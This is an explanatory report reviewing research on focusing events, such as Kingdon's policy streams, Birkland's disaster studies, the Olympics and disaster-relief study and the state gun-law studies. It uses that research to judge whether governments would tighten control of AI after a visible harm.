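# Focusing events and regulation after disasters as evidence for how governments will respond to AI

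## What a focusing event is and how one can lead to regulation

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and visible harm, such as an oil spill, a plane crash or a terrorist attack, that draws public and policymaker attention to a problem at the same time. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, in a book about why the United States government takes up some problems and not others. Researchers have since used it mainly to study disasters and whether laws follow them.

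Their work is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some estimates of AI risk assume that once an AI system has done visible harm, governments will tighten control of the technology before a larger harm occurs. People who write about AI risk call the smaller harm, or a near miss that reveals the same danger, a warning shot. Because the record of harm from AI is still short, the main evidence for or against this assumption comes from how often and how quickly governments acted after disasters involving older hazards, and whether their rules lasted.

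### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for crises or disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and the personal experiences of policymakers. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposed limiting the term to crises or disasters, because symbols and personal experiences have no definite time and place.

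Disaster researchers favour a stricter definition from political scientist Thomas Birkland's 1997 book, reproduced in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Under this definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or a "community of interest", meaning people who share something other than a place. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same moment.

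The definition covers possible future harm, so it includes accidents that hurt nobody. The requirement that an event be sudden excludes many others, including COVID-19, which may be the largest public emergency of recent decades. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not meet the definition because it was not sudden, experts had expected it, and it was not confined to one area. It still had a profound effect on the agenda of Congress, so an event can get a great deal of attention without meeting the definition.

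Birkland calls an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will draw. He describes his theory as "retrodictive", meaning that researchers can judge an event's influence only from what happens afterwards. He looks for effects in the following two years.

The word "potential" matters most when measuring how often disasters lead to laws. If a researcher lists only disasters that caught the public's attention and changed the law, the share followed by a law will be 100 percent, because the researcher picked them for that reason. A usable rate needs a list based on the features of the events alone, including the many accidents that hardly anyone outside the industry remembers. DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters never set off the kind of mobilisation that changes an agenda.

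### Three accounts of what follows a disaster

Kingdon thought of problems, proposals and politics as three separate streams, each moving at its own pace, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*. He rejected the idea that policymaking follows a tidy sequence in which politicians notice a problem, officials draw up the options and politicians pick the best one.

The problem stream contains far more problems than any government can attend to. Statistics and reports on existing programmes draw attention to some of them, and a disaster can make one a priority overnight. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups work on proposals, often for years and often with some other problem in mind. They trim a proposal until it looks workable, is affordable and has some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians.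 Kingdon called this "softening". The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds power.

A policy window is the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon called the people who try to bring the three together policy entrepreneurs. They are politicians, lobbyists or officials who keep a favoured proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone uses them.

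Kingdon's theory predicts that a disaster will lead to a law if a detailed proposal already exists and the people in power want it. It also predicts that much of the law's content will predate the disaster. The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 fits these predictions well. According to Birkland, the first major product was the USA Patriot Act, a set of criminal-justice measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. Congress established the Department of Homeland Security in late 2002. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, when the Act and the department were already in place.

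The theory explains past laws more easily than it predicts new ones. Once a law has passed, a researcher can usually find a problem, a proposal and a political motive that coincided. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, cites an earlier review of more than 300 articles, which found that analysts used Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their definitions. The theory is a good guide to what to look for after an AI disaster, such as a draft bill and someone in power who wants it, but it doesn't give the probability that regulation will follow.

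Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones instead asked why most policies stay the same for decades while a few change drastically in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Cairney's textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) explains that senior politicians can deal with only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to small communities of officials and interest groups. Such a community may hold a policy monopoly, in which its members agree on what the problem is and keep outsiders away by presenting it as technical, dull or already solved. Policy then changes in small steps.

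The monopoly breaks when outsiders persuade others to see the issue differently, for instance to see nuclear power as a danger instead of a source of cheap energy. Excluded groups take their case to another committee, a court or another level of government. As attention rises, more institutions claim a role, which draws more attention. Baumgartner and Jones found that policy communities in tobacco, pesticides, airlines, trucking and several other fields had collapsed or changed radically in this way.

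On this account, most disasters should change little, because the specialists respond by adjusting a detail or two, while a small number should contribute to very large changes. The average effect of a disaster would therefore describe neither group well. Cairney also warns against equating a burst of change with a single event, since an event can start a process that runs for years.

The burst of change can also come before the focusing event. Birkland cites Baumgartner and Jones's finding that the old regime for American nuclear power, in which one agency both promoted and policed the industry, had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. A more sceptical regulator had replaced it, and the prospects for new civilian plants were already poor. The accident therefore can't explain the whole change, though many people believe it brought down the industry. Birkland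 thinks focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but do not create new policy by themselves.

Anthony Downs was concerned with the public's interest and how it fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm over most domestic crises in America reflects a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom more than it reflects real changes in conditions. His cycle has five stages:

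1. The problem exists, but the public has not noticed it.
2. The public discovers it with alarm, and is enthusiastic about solving it.
3. People realise what a solution would cost.
4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, others feel threatened by the prospect of change or are simply bored, and, as Simonpoli (2023) notes in a student guide to the theory, a newer issue is usually claiming attention by then.
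5. The issue drops into a long limbo, with occasional revivals.

A disaster can start the second stage of Downs's cycle. Downs predicts that people will then realise what a law would cost, but he left it unclear whether this usually happens before or after the law is passed. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, recognised that the order matters. If people realise the cost before a legislature has acted, the effort may come to nothing, but if they realise it afterwards, the surge of interest has already produced programmes and agencies, with staff and clients who will defend them.

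Peters and Hogwood then tested the cycle against 2,071 cases between 1933 and mid-1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished one of its organisations. They found that activity came in peaks. In welfare, for example, they counted 7 changes in the 1950s, 35 in the 1960s and 25 in the 1970s and early 1980s. Across the policy areas they could compare, activity fell after the peak decade but was still on average 66 percent higher than before it.

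This evidence bears only indirectly on disasters, because the New Deal, the Second World War and the social programmes of the 1960s account for much of the peaking, and a new federal office is not the same as a new safety rule. It still suggests that passing a law while attention is high has lasting value, which someone who had read only Downs might doubt. DeLeo and colleagues agree, and contrast Downs with Birkland, who holds that events can produce long-term institutional change. Their main example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

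### The forms a response can take

"The government responded" can mean very different things, and estimates of how often governments respond depend heavily on which of them count.

| Form | Who makes it | Does it bind companies? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Yes | Needs a majority, and often needs detailed rules before anything changes in practice |
| Agency rule | A regulator, under powers it already has | Yes | Cannot go beyond those powers |
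| Emergency order | A regulator or the head of government | Yes, usually for a limited time | Lapses unless something permanent replaces it |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies, often at a government's urging | No | Companies can leave it or ignore it |
| Inquiry | A commission, a legislative committee or an accident investigator | No | Someone else has to adopt the recommendations |

A protective response is a binding statute, rule or order that tightens control of the risk the event revealed. Inquiries and voluntary agreements do not count. They may lead to binding rules later, or reduce pressure that would otherwise have forced a government to legislate.

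Not every law passed after a disaster is a protective response, either. DeLeo and colleagues caution that many such laws do little more than send extra money to existing institutions, and that a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned from the event. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that after the 1999 Columbine school shooting, people blamed guns, video games, music, parents, communities and poorly funded schools. Congress responded more narrowly, with harsher criminal penalties and money for school security and violence prevention. The Constitution limits what Congress can do about entertainment, and public schools are mostly a local matter. Careful researchers could disagree about whether laws like these count as a protective response.

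### From the event to a lasting rule

An event leads to lasting regulation in five steps: it draws attention, someone proposes a rule, the proposal is enacted, the rule takes effect, and the rule survives. This sequence can vary. Kingdon would expect the proposal to exist before the event, and a regulator with enough power can issue a rule without new legislation. But the process can stop at any step, and the losses compound. To use invented figures, if 80% of the events that reached each step passed it, only about one in three events would end in a lasting rule (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

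An estimate that relies on governments to respond to AI harm needs four quantities from the historical record. The response rate is the share of potential focusing events that a protective response follows within a stated time:

*response rate = events followed by a protective response within T years ÷ all potential focusing events*

The choice of T matters because two years may be enough to see attention rise and fall but too short to see a statute pass. Laws can also be hard to credit to a single event. DeLeo and colleagues report research in which policy windows tended to open as experience of a problem built up, rather than after one-off events. If a law passes only after a third accident, the formula counts the first two as failures even though they helped to bring it about. The formula can also credit a disaster with a law that would have passed anyway, so the rate is most informative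 when compared with the rate at which similar laws pass in years without a disaster.

The second quantity is the direction of the change in regulation. Governments can loosen control after a disaster as well as tighten it, and a count of laws passed would not distinguish the two.

The lag is the time from the event to a stated later step, which may be the first bill, the statute or the rule taking effect. These steps can be far apart. People are protected only once the rule is in force, so measuring the lag to the first bill makes governments look faster than they are.

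Durability is how long a rule stays in force and regulators keep enforcing it. The opposite is rollback, in which a legislature repeals the rule, a regulator weakens it, or officials stop enforcing it while it remains on the books. For AI, lag and durability matter as much as the response rate, because a rule can't prevent the larger harm if it arrives after that harm or lapses before it.

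## Why some disasters get attention and others do not

The attention a disaster gets depends partly on deaths and damage, but also on what else is in the news that week and whether people with expertise and a proposal are ready to explain what the event means. Most of the evidence comes from natural disasters and from the United States, so applying it to accidents with a new technology takes some inference.

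### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

Birkland, in *After Disaster*, the 1997 book that supplied the strict definition of a focusing event, compared four kinds of disaster to find out why some change the political agenda more than others. He looked at news coverage and at what witnesses told Congress. In a later lecture, Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, summarised his explanation as a "political model", in which attention to a disaster depends on:

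- how much the media cover it
- the deaths and damage it causes
- its scope, such as the number of people in the affected area
- mobilisation, meaning how many voices join the discussion
- tone, meaning the attitudes those voices express towards existing policy

The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, and tone matters more for earthquakes. Birkland argues that this is because there is more "politics" in earthquakes, and testimony to Congress supports him. Witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief. Otherwise, earthquake witnesses talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which grew out of a 1977 law and aims to limit damage from future earthquakes. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about relief whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. A hurricane could therefore attract a lot of attention and money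 without much pressure on Congress to prevent damage from the next one.

Birkland gives several reasons why earthquakes have influenced policy more than hurricanes. Earthquakes come without warning, which creates more dread, and several large ones have struck California, which had the expertise to act on what it learned. Protection against them depends mostly on engineering. Hurricanes come with warnings, so people evacuate and get used to them, and protection often means restricting where people may build, which is unpopular. The only hurricane he found with a comparable influence on state policy was Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. The federal government had no programme for wind hazards until 2004, 27 years after the earthquake law.

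These reasons are plausible, but earthquakes and hurricanes differ in all these ways at once. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the lack of warning and how much comes from the large community of earthquake scientists and engineers.

### How groups expand or contain an event

Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most focusing events change which issues dominate their policy field, and that interest groups often try to expand or contain the issue afterwards. Groups that want change need people to see the event as evidence of a general problem, and to keep paying attention to that problem after reporters move on.

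Birkland thinks hurricanes had no community of experts comparable to the one behind earthquake policy. Earthquake specialists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, and structural engineering grew into a discipline from the 1930s. A large earthquake in Alaska in 1964 prompted the first ideas for a national policy. Scientists and allies such as Senator Alan Cranston and Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, then kept the subject on the agenda until Congress passed the Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977.

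Opponents of change can try to deny that there is a problem. California's boosters, who promoted the state to settlers and investors, did this after the earthquakes of 1906 and 1925. When an earthquake hit Long Beach in 1933, the damage was too close to Los Angeles for denial to work well, and the state passed the Field Act to make school buildings safer.

A company can also admit the harm but attribute it to a narrow cause. Birkland gives examples from three corporate disasters. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill was attributed to an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. Jack in the Box, a restaurant chain whose hamburgers had poisoned customers, blamed its suppliers, and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor for its 1996 crash. If the public accepts that a drunk captain caused an oil spill, the obvious remedy is to punish the captain, and the rules for tankers can stay as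 they are. DeLeo and colleagues add that claiming nobody could have foreseen the event shifts responsibility from people to chance.

On bitterly contested issues, groups may instead flood the debate with their own account of the problem and its solution, leaving their rivals less room. DeLeo and colleagues suggest this is one reason school shootings attract so much attention but seldom change policy. The number of news stories or speeches after an AI accident would likewise be a flawed measure of pressure to regulate, because some would come from people trying to prevent regulation.

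### Evidence that attention itself has an effect

Comparisons of this kind can't show that attention makes governments act. Severe disasters get more coverage and more government help, so coverage and help would rise together even if officials ignored the news. Officials who have already decided to help may also tip off journalists. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, addressed these problems by looking for something that changes how much coverage a disaster gets but is unrelated to its severity.

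Their first measure of competing news was whether the Olympic Games were on. The Games fill time on the evening news, and their dates are set years ahead, so they have nothing to do with when a flood or an earthquake strikes abroad. The second measure, which they called news pressure, was the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three items. It rises when there is other big news, such as the verdict in the O.J. Simpson trial.

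The study covered 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American network news reported on roughly one in ten, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19 percent. The study tested whether competing news reduces coverage and relief, and two storms in India illustrate the idea. The first killed 250 people at a time with little other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief. About a year later, a storm killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover the storm, and its victims received no American relief.

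The same pattern held across the whole sample. During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 5 or 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill three times as many people as a disaster at an ordinary time to have the same chance of relief. A disaster when news pressure was highest had to kill nearly six times as many as one when it was lowest.

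The effect of coverage on relief varied widely between disasters. Some disasters are so large that they will get relief whether or not the networks cover them, and many are so small that they won't get it either way. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points on average, but by around 70 points for disasters that the networks would cover only when little else was happening.

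That larger estimate comes, roughly, from dividing the change in relief by the change in coverage. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3, which suggests that about three quarters of the disasters that lost coverage also lost relief. The same calculation using only the Olympics gives 110 percent, which is impossible and shows how imprecise these figures are. The evidence that coverage affects relief is much stronger than the evidence about the size of the effect. The combined estimate has a standard error of 25 points, so the true effect could easily be 40 points or 90.

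One objection is that the Olympics might distract officials directly, rather than through the news. Eisensee and Strömberg removed the four Summer Games that had caused political disputes, and the effect on relief was just as large. They also dropped the one-third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year, because a national crisis might well keep an ambassador busy but an average news day should not. The estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, though it was less certain with less data.

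A larger worry is that the result may not apply to regulation. Relief is quick, popular and cheap to start. For most of the period studied, an ambassador could release at most $25,000 by declaring a disaster. A safety rule takes much longer and usually has organised opponents. Eisensee and Strömberg thought that news would influence domestic policy in similar ways, but they did not test this, and they left technological accidents out of the sample. If the effect applies to regulation even partly, the response to an AI accident will depend partly on what else is in the news that week.

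Heavy coverage also does not guarantee a law. By Eisensee and Strömberg's measure, the accident at Three Mile Island produced the biggest news day of 1979, while the *Exxon Valdez* spill produced neither of the two biggest news days of 1989. Yet the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, and Birkland found weaker results from Three Mile Island, where opinion was already polarised.

### COVID-19 and numbing

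COVID-19 did not meet the strict definition of a focusing event because it was neither sudden nor local, and because officials knew about it before the public did. DeLeo and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration issued emergency testing protocols on January 4, 2020, two days before the *New York Times* first reported the outbreak. Widespread coverage began only in February and March.

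DeLeo and colleagues then measured attention to new diseases in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. They report that an increase of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300 percent more stories in the *New York Times*. These percentages are probably too low, because DeLeo and colleagues took them directly from the coefficients of a logarithmic model. Converting the coefficients properly gives about twice as many entries and thirty times as many stories. By August 2020 Congress had passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19. The laws dealt with relief, testing and the running of existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic.

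The pandemic may also have made people pay less attention to later disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that the flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation weakened both focusing events and the stories people use to explain them. The article compares Google searches over one year for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Public interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it.

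This evidence is preliminary because it covers only six storms, and hurricanes differ a lot in strength and in where they land. Competition from other news, rather than numbing, could explain the fall during the pandemic. It explains the later fall less well, though people may have started getting their storm news from somewhere other than a Google search.

Other evidence suggests that people don't stop paying attention merely because a similar disaster happened recently. Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" in the media and found that a disaster was about 7 percent more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. Scientific American describes a study of 65 million tweets about 18 hurricanes between 2010 and 2021, in which posts about climate change jumped when the storms hit. Neither result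 rules out a slow decline in attention over several years.

### What predicts attention

Suddenness is a good predictor of news coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg found that American networks covered around 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters, but less than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. After adjusting for country, date and the number of people affected, they estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. The ratio depends heavily on their statistical model, but the gap is very large. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, wildfires and accidents drew heavy foreign coverage, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures drew less. This suggests that the preference for sudden events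 extends beyond natural disasters and American television.

Attention also depends on who the victims are and what happens to them. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, ten times as many deaths raised the chance of news coverage by about 10 percentage points, but ten times as many people injured, homeless or otherwise affected raised it by only 3. Both increases raised the chance of relief by about 10 points, so officials gave more weight to nonfatal harm than the networks did. An African disaster needed about 45 times as many deaths as a European one to have the same chance of coverage. These results fit the idea that people respond most to victims they can identify, but they are not a direct test of it.

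The evidence that a visible cause matters comes from individual disasters. The Long Beach earthquake brought down a school, and the Field Act then regulated school buildings. Hurricane Andrew exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes, and Florida then changed its code and its enforcement. DeLeo and colleagues note that how people frame a disaster narrows the solutions they consider. When the cause is visible, a company has a harder time blaming something more convenient.

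Competing news is the explanation with the best causal evidence, which comes from the Olympics, and research on chance timing in other kinds of news is consistent with it. The political scientist Amber Boydstun and her colleagues studied "media storms", which are sudden surges of coverage that last at least a week. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, they compared pairs of similar events in which only one set off a storm. To do so, a dramatic event also needed free space in the news and a link to recent stories or a debate already under way. Advocates can prepare that debate in advance, but they can't control how much other news there is.

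## How often disasters are followed by new safety law, and in which direction

Attention is only the first step towards a rule, and much of what people believe about the later steps comes from famous disasters. A few research teams have instead used long lists of events, including forgotten ones, to check whether policy changed more where the events were worse or more frequent.

Disasters do not reliably lead to stronger protections. Countries that suffer unusually bad natural disasters do not improve their disaster policy more than other countries. In the United States, state legislators propose more gun bills after a mass shooting, but the clearest change in the laws they pass is that Republican legislatures loosen gun control.

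### Natural disasters and national policy

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested what they call the "disaster-reform hypothesis", that disasters push governments to reduce the risk of future ones. They measured policy using progress scores from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations programme that began in 2005 and set out 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, in areas such as early warning, education and emergency preparedness. Participating governments scored their own progress on each activity from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement), in four rounds between 2007 and 2015.

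For each of 85 countries, the researchers averaged the scores separately for 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, and took the difference as the change in policy. They measured how bad 2007–2011 had been by the number of disasters, deaths and people affected, and by the economic losses. A flood that is routine in one country may be a shock in another, so they compared each country with its own history, drawn from a database of 10,976 natural hazard events between 1970 and 2011. A value of 2 for deaths means that deaths were twice the country's long-run average.

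Policy did not improve more after years with worse disasters. Averaged over all the tests, a country whose disasters were twice as bad as usual improved by 0.08 points less on the five-point scale than a country with typical disasters. Only six of the tests gave a statistically significant result. A difference this small is best read as no association, rather than as evidence that disasters make policy worse.

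Individual countries varied a great deal. Japan's economic losses were more than three times their long-run average, largely because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, but its policy score did not change. Chile's losses were more than five times their average, and its score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise in the study. The largest rise was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

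About three quarters of the countries reported better policy in the second period than in the first, and those without severe disasters improved at least as much as those with them. Someone who studied only the countries with severe disasters would see that many had improved and might credit the disasters.

Governments scored their own policies in this study, so they may have exaggerated. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that governments had little to gain from exaggerating, because taking part was voluntary and no money or penalty depended on the scores. They also compared the reports from Swaziland and Chile, the two countries whose scores rose most, with the academic literature. This check can catch a government that overstated its progress, but not one that improved its policy without raising its score.

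Consistent exaggeration would not bias the results much, because the study measures changes within each country, and a government that always scores itself a point too high will still show the right change. The results would be biased if a disaster changed how officials score themselves. When a flood exposes gaps in a warning system, honest officials might lower their score even while they are fixing the gaps. This would hide a real response, and it could explain why the association is slightly negative. To explain the whole result, though, the harsher scoring would have to cancel the real improvement almost exactly, across several measures of severity.

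Two other limits of the study matter more for predicting regulation. The scores cover planning, research and education as well as binding rules, so a country could pass a strict building code without changing its average much. The researchers also left out nine countries that had no disasters in 2007–2011. The study therefore compares bad years with ordinary years, and can't show whether countries that have a disaster do more than countries that have none.

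### Natural disasters and cities

Local officials are closer to the damage and to angry residents, so they might respond where national governments do not. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*. They matched 673 disasters with 3,604 actions that cities reported in 2018 and 2019 to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data. The actions ranged from flood defences and evacuation routes to biodiversity monitoring. The researchers counted the disasters that had hit each city's region in the previous five years.

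Of the actions cities reported, 47 percent targeted a type of disaster that had recently struck the region. This doesn't show that the disasters prompted the actions, because a city on a flood plain has reason to build flood defences whether or not it flooded recently. Once the researchers accounted for city size, national political institutions and the time since the last disaster, the number of disasters no longer predicted how many actions a city took against the same hazard, and the number of deaths had almost no predictive power.

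In politically stable countries, and in countries that appoint officials on merit, cities did take more action against a hazard when it had recently caused larger economic losses. The study found no such effect in less stable or less meritocratic countries. The researchers suggest that expensive disasters mobilise powerful economic interests, while groups of victims have fewer resources. Wealth could also explain the difference between countries, since 227 of the 229 cities in the most stable countries were in high-income countries, which have more property to lose and more money to spend on protecting it.

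More frequent disasters were also associated with fewer actions against hazards that had not struck recently. If this reflects a real effect, experiencing one kind of disaster leads a city to prepare less for others. That would be evidence against the idea that a small accident prepares a government for a larger accident of a different kind.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Cities chose what to report, and most of them were in richer countries. The economic losses are national totals. The data also don't show when cities adopted each action, so some actions may be older than the disasters that supposedly caused them.

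### Mass shootings and state gun laws

American gun policy allows a more direct test than these two studies, which don't count laws. The fifty state legislatures write most gun policy and keep a record of every bill. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, a working paper by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), covers 20,409 gun bills from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It also lists 169 mass shootings, defined as shootings that killed at least four people, including at least three who were not relatives or partners of the attacker, and had no link to gangs, drugs or other crime.

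They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that had a shooting with the change over the same period in states that did not. If gun bills become more common everywhere in some year, the increase shows up in both groups and cancels out. If a state always passes many gun laws, comparing it with its own past removes that difference too. Their model for the number of bills or laws *y* in state *s* and year *t* was:

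*expected y = exp(state effect + year effect + state trend + β × shooting in the previous year + controls)*

For bills, the estimate of β was 0.143. A shooting therefore raised the number of gun bills the next year by about 15 percent (e^0.143 ≈ 1.15), or 2.4 extra bills in the average state.

The method works only if the timing of shootings is unrelated to what a legislature was already going to do. That is plausible, and the researchers tested it. Of 32 state characteristics, only unemployment predicted shootings, and it was associated with fewer gun bills, so it could not have caused the increase. When the researchers randomly assigned imaginary shootings to states, they found no effect.

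The response was out of proportion to the number of deaths. Mass shootings caused about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths in this period. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Deadlier shootings led to more bills, and so did shootings with more television coverage, but the two effects are hard to separate because the deadliest shootings get the most coverage.

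The 15 percent figure includes bills to loosen gun control as well as bills to tighten it. To separate the two, the researchers hired eight people to classify the bills that became law, without telling them what the study was about. Two of them read each law's summary, and the analysis used only the 37 percent of laws that both classified as tightening gun control or both as loosening it. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the paper's coefficients and standard errors.

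| Outcome in the year after a shooting | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +15% | +1% to +32% |
| All gun laws | +9% | −6% to +27% |
| Tightening laws, all legislatures | −5% | −22% to +16% |
| Tightening laws, Democratic legislatures | +1% | −24% to +33% |
| Loosening laws, Democratic legislatures | −22% | −63% to +68% |
| Loosening laws, Republican legislatures | +123% | +34% to +270% |

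There is no sign that shootings led states to tighten gun control. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest increase, especially under Democrats, but a large average increase is unlikely.

Shootings that killed ten or more people may be different. Luca and colleagues found that the number of laws tightening gun control increased significantly after these shootings under both parties. The result rests on only 11 cases, each one state in one year, so it could easily be due to chance. It still deserves some weight, because people who expect an AI disaster to bring regulation usually imagine something much worse than a typical shooting.

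The clearest effect on laws was in states with Republican legislatures, where the number of laws loosening gun control roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. The base was low, at one such law every four years in the average state, but the effect is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Supporters of these laws see them as a response to the danger. After the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida allowed teachers and volunteers to carry guns in schools, and a Republican legislator argued that this would let "the good guys" stop an attacker. In the year after a shooting at Santa Fe High School, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons. A disaster can therefore convince both sides that a problem is urgent without bringing them closer to agreeing on a solution.

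This study could not detect a national response. The year effect in the model absorbs anything that happens in all states at once, and the data do not include federal laws. In 2012, an attacker killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. If all fifty states had tightened their laws equally in response, the model would have shown no effect. The researchers found no significant change in the number of bills or laws in neighbouring states, but a shooting that dominates national news need not affect neighbours more than other states. The study may therefore miss most of the response to the events that get the most attention. An accident involving a product used across the country would also be more likely to produce a national response than a local one.

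### Whether legislators change their votes

Extra bills will not lead to stricter laws if legislators who opposed gun control keep voting against it. In the preprint *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2026) used votes on gun bills between 2011 and 2022 to examine whether legislators vote differently after a shooting in their district. The Giffords Law Center, a group that campaigns against gun violence, had rated each bill as strengthening or weakening gun control. Chen and Kappelman used these ratings and the votes to estimate a position on gun policy for each of 14,585 state legislators in each year. They then compared 90 legislators whose districts had one of 53 mass shootings with legislators whose districts never had one.

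On average, the shootings did not change the legislators' positions. The estimate was close to zero and precise enough to rule out an average shift larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the gap between the parties. Chen and Kappelman also found no significant change when they looked separately at Democrats, Republicans, school shootings, and shootings that killed nine or more people. The affected districts did not go on to elect representatives with different positions either.

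Sandy Hook shows how a single case can mislead. John McKinney, the Republican state senator for the area, helped pass a strict gun law after the shooting, and his voting score shifted towards gun control. But nearly all of that shift came between 2011 and 2012, and the shooting was on December 14, 2012, so most of it probably came before the shooting. Chen and Kappelman also found that shifts this large were just as common among legislators whose districts had no shooting.

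Chen and Kappelman attribute legislators' failure to move on guns to pressure from parties and interest groups. They interviewed five California legislators who had represented districts with a mass shooting. Some said they wanted to use the moment, but one Republican said the party had warned that each tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. Chen and Kappelman couldn't verify this, and five interviews in the state with the widest gap between the parties on guns can't establish why legislators elsewhere did not move.

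Like the study of gun laws, this one compares people close to a shooting with people further away. The scores show where legislators stand relative to one another, so a shift towards gun control by a whole legislature would not show up in them. The result is strong evidence that a shooting in a legislator's own district makes little difference to their votes, but weaker evidence that shootings make no difference to votes at all.

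### Why bills rise more reliably than laws

A single legislator can introduce a bill, which is an easy way to show concern even if the bill has no chance of passing. To become law, it needs a majority and usually the governor's signature. Only about one in six of the gun bills that Luca and colleagues collected became law.

The two gun studies suggest that a shooting changes what legislators talk about and propose more than it changes what they are willing to vote for. If votes don't change, the majority party decides what to do with the extra attention. Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect this. Republican legislatures had the votes to loosen gun laws, and their supporters were well organised. According to research that Luca and colleagues cite, gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association.

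This does not explain why Democratic legislatures, where Democrats also had majorities, did not clearly tighten their laws. They may already have been passing stricter laws steadily, leaving little to add after a shooting. Their voters were also less likely than Republican voters to write letters or donate money over guns. The study may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

Some of the difference between bills and laws may also be statistical. The average state introduced about 16 gun bills a year but passed fewer than three gun laws, and the same percentage change is harder to detect in smaller numbers. The estimate for all gun laws was a 9 percent rise, with a confidence interval that easily includes the 15 percent found for bills. The studies therefore don't prove that laws respond less than bills. They are better evidence that the direction of new laws depends on who is in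 power.

These studies estimate how much more policy changes after an event, or after a worse one, but none reports the share of events followed by a new law. For gun laws, that share would be high but mean little, because the average state passed 0.7 tightening laws a year over the whole period, so many shootings would have been followed by one soon afterward by chance.

### How well these events stand in for technological accidents

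None of these studies covers technological accidents such as chemical leaks, plane crashes or reactor failures, and there are reasons to expect governments to respond more strongly to those. Unlike an earthquake, an industrial accident often has a company to blame, although Birkland's corporate cases showed that the company can still steer the blame towards a careless employee or a supplier. A government can also place most of the burden of new safety rules on one industry, whereas much of the protection against natural hazards involves restricting where and how ordinary people build. Finally, paying for relief and rebuilding is an easy alternative to regulation after a natural disaster, but it does not make a dangerous machine safer.

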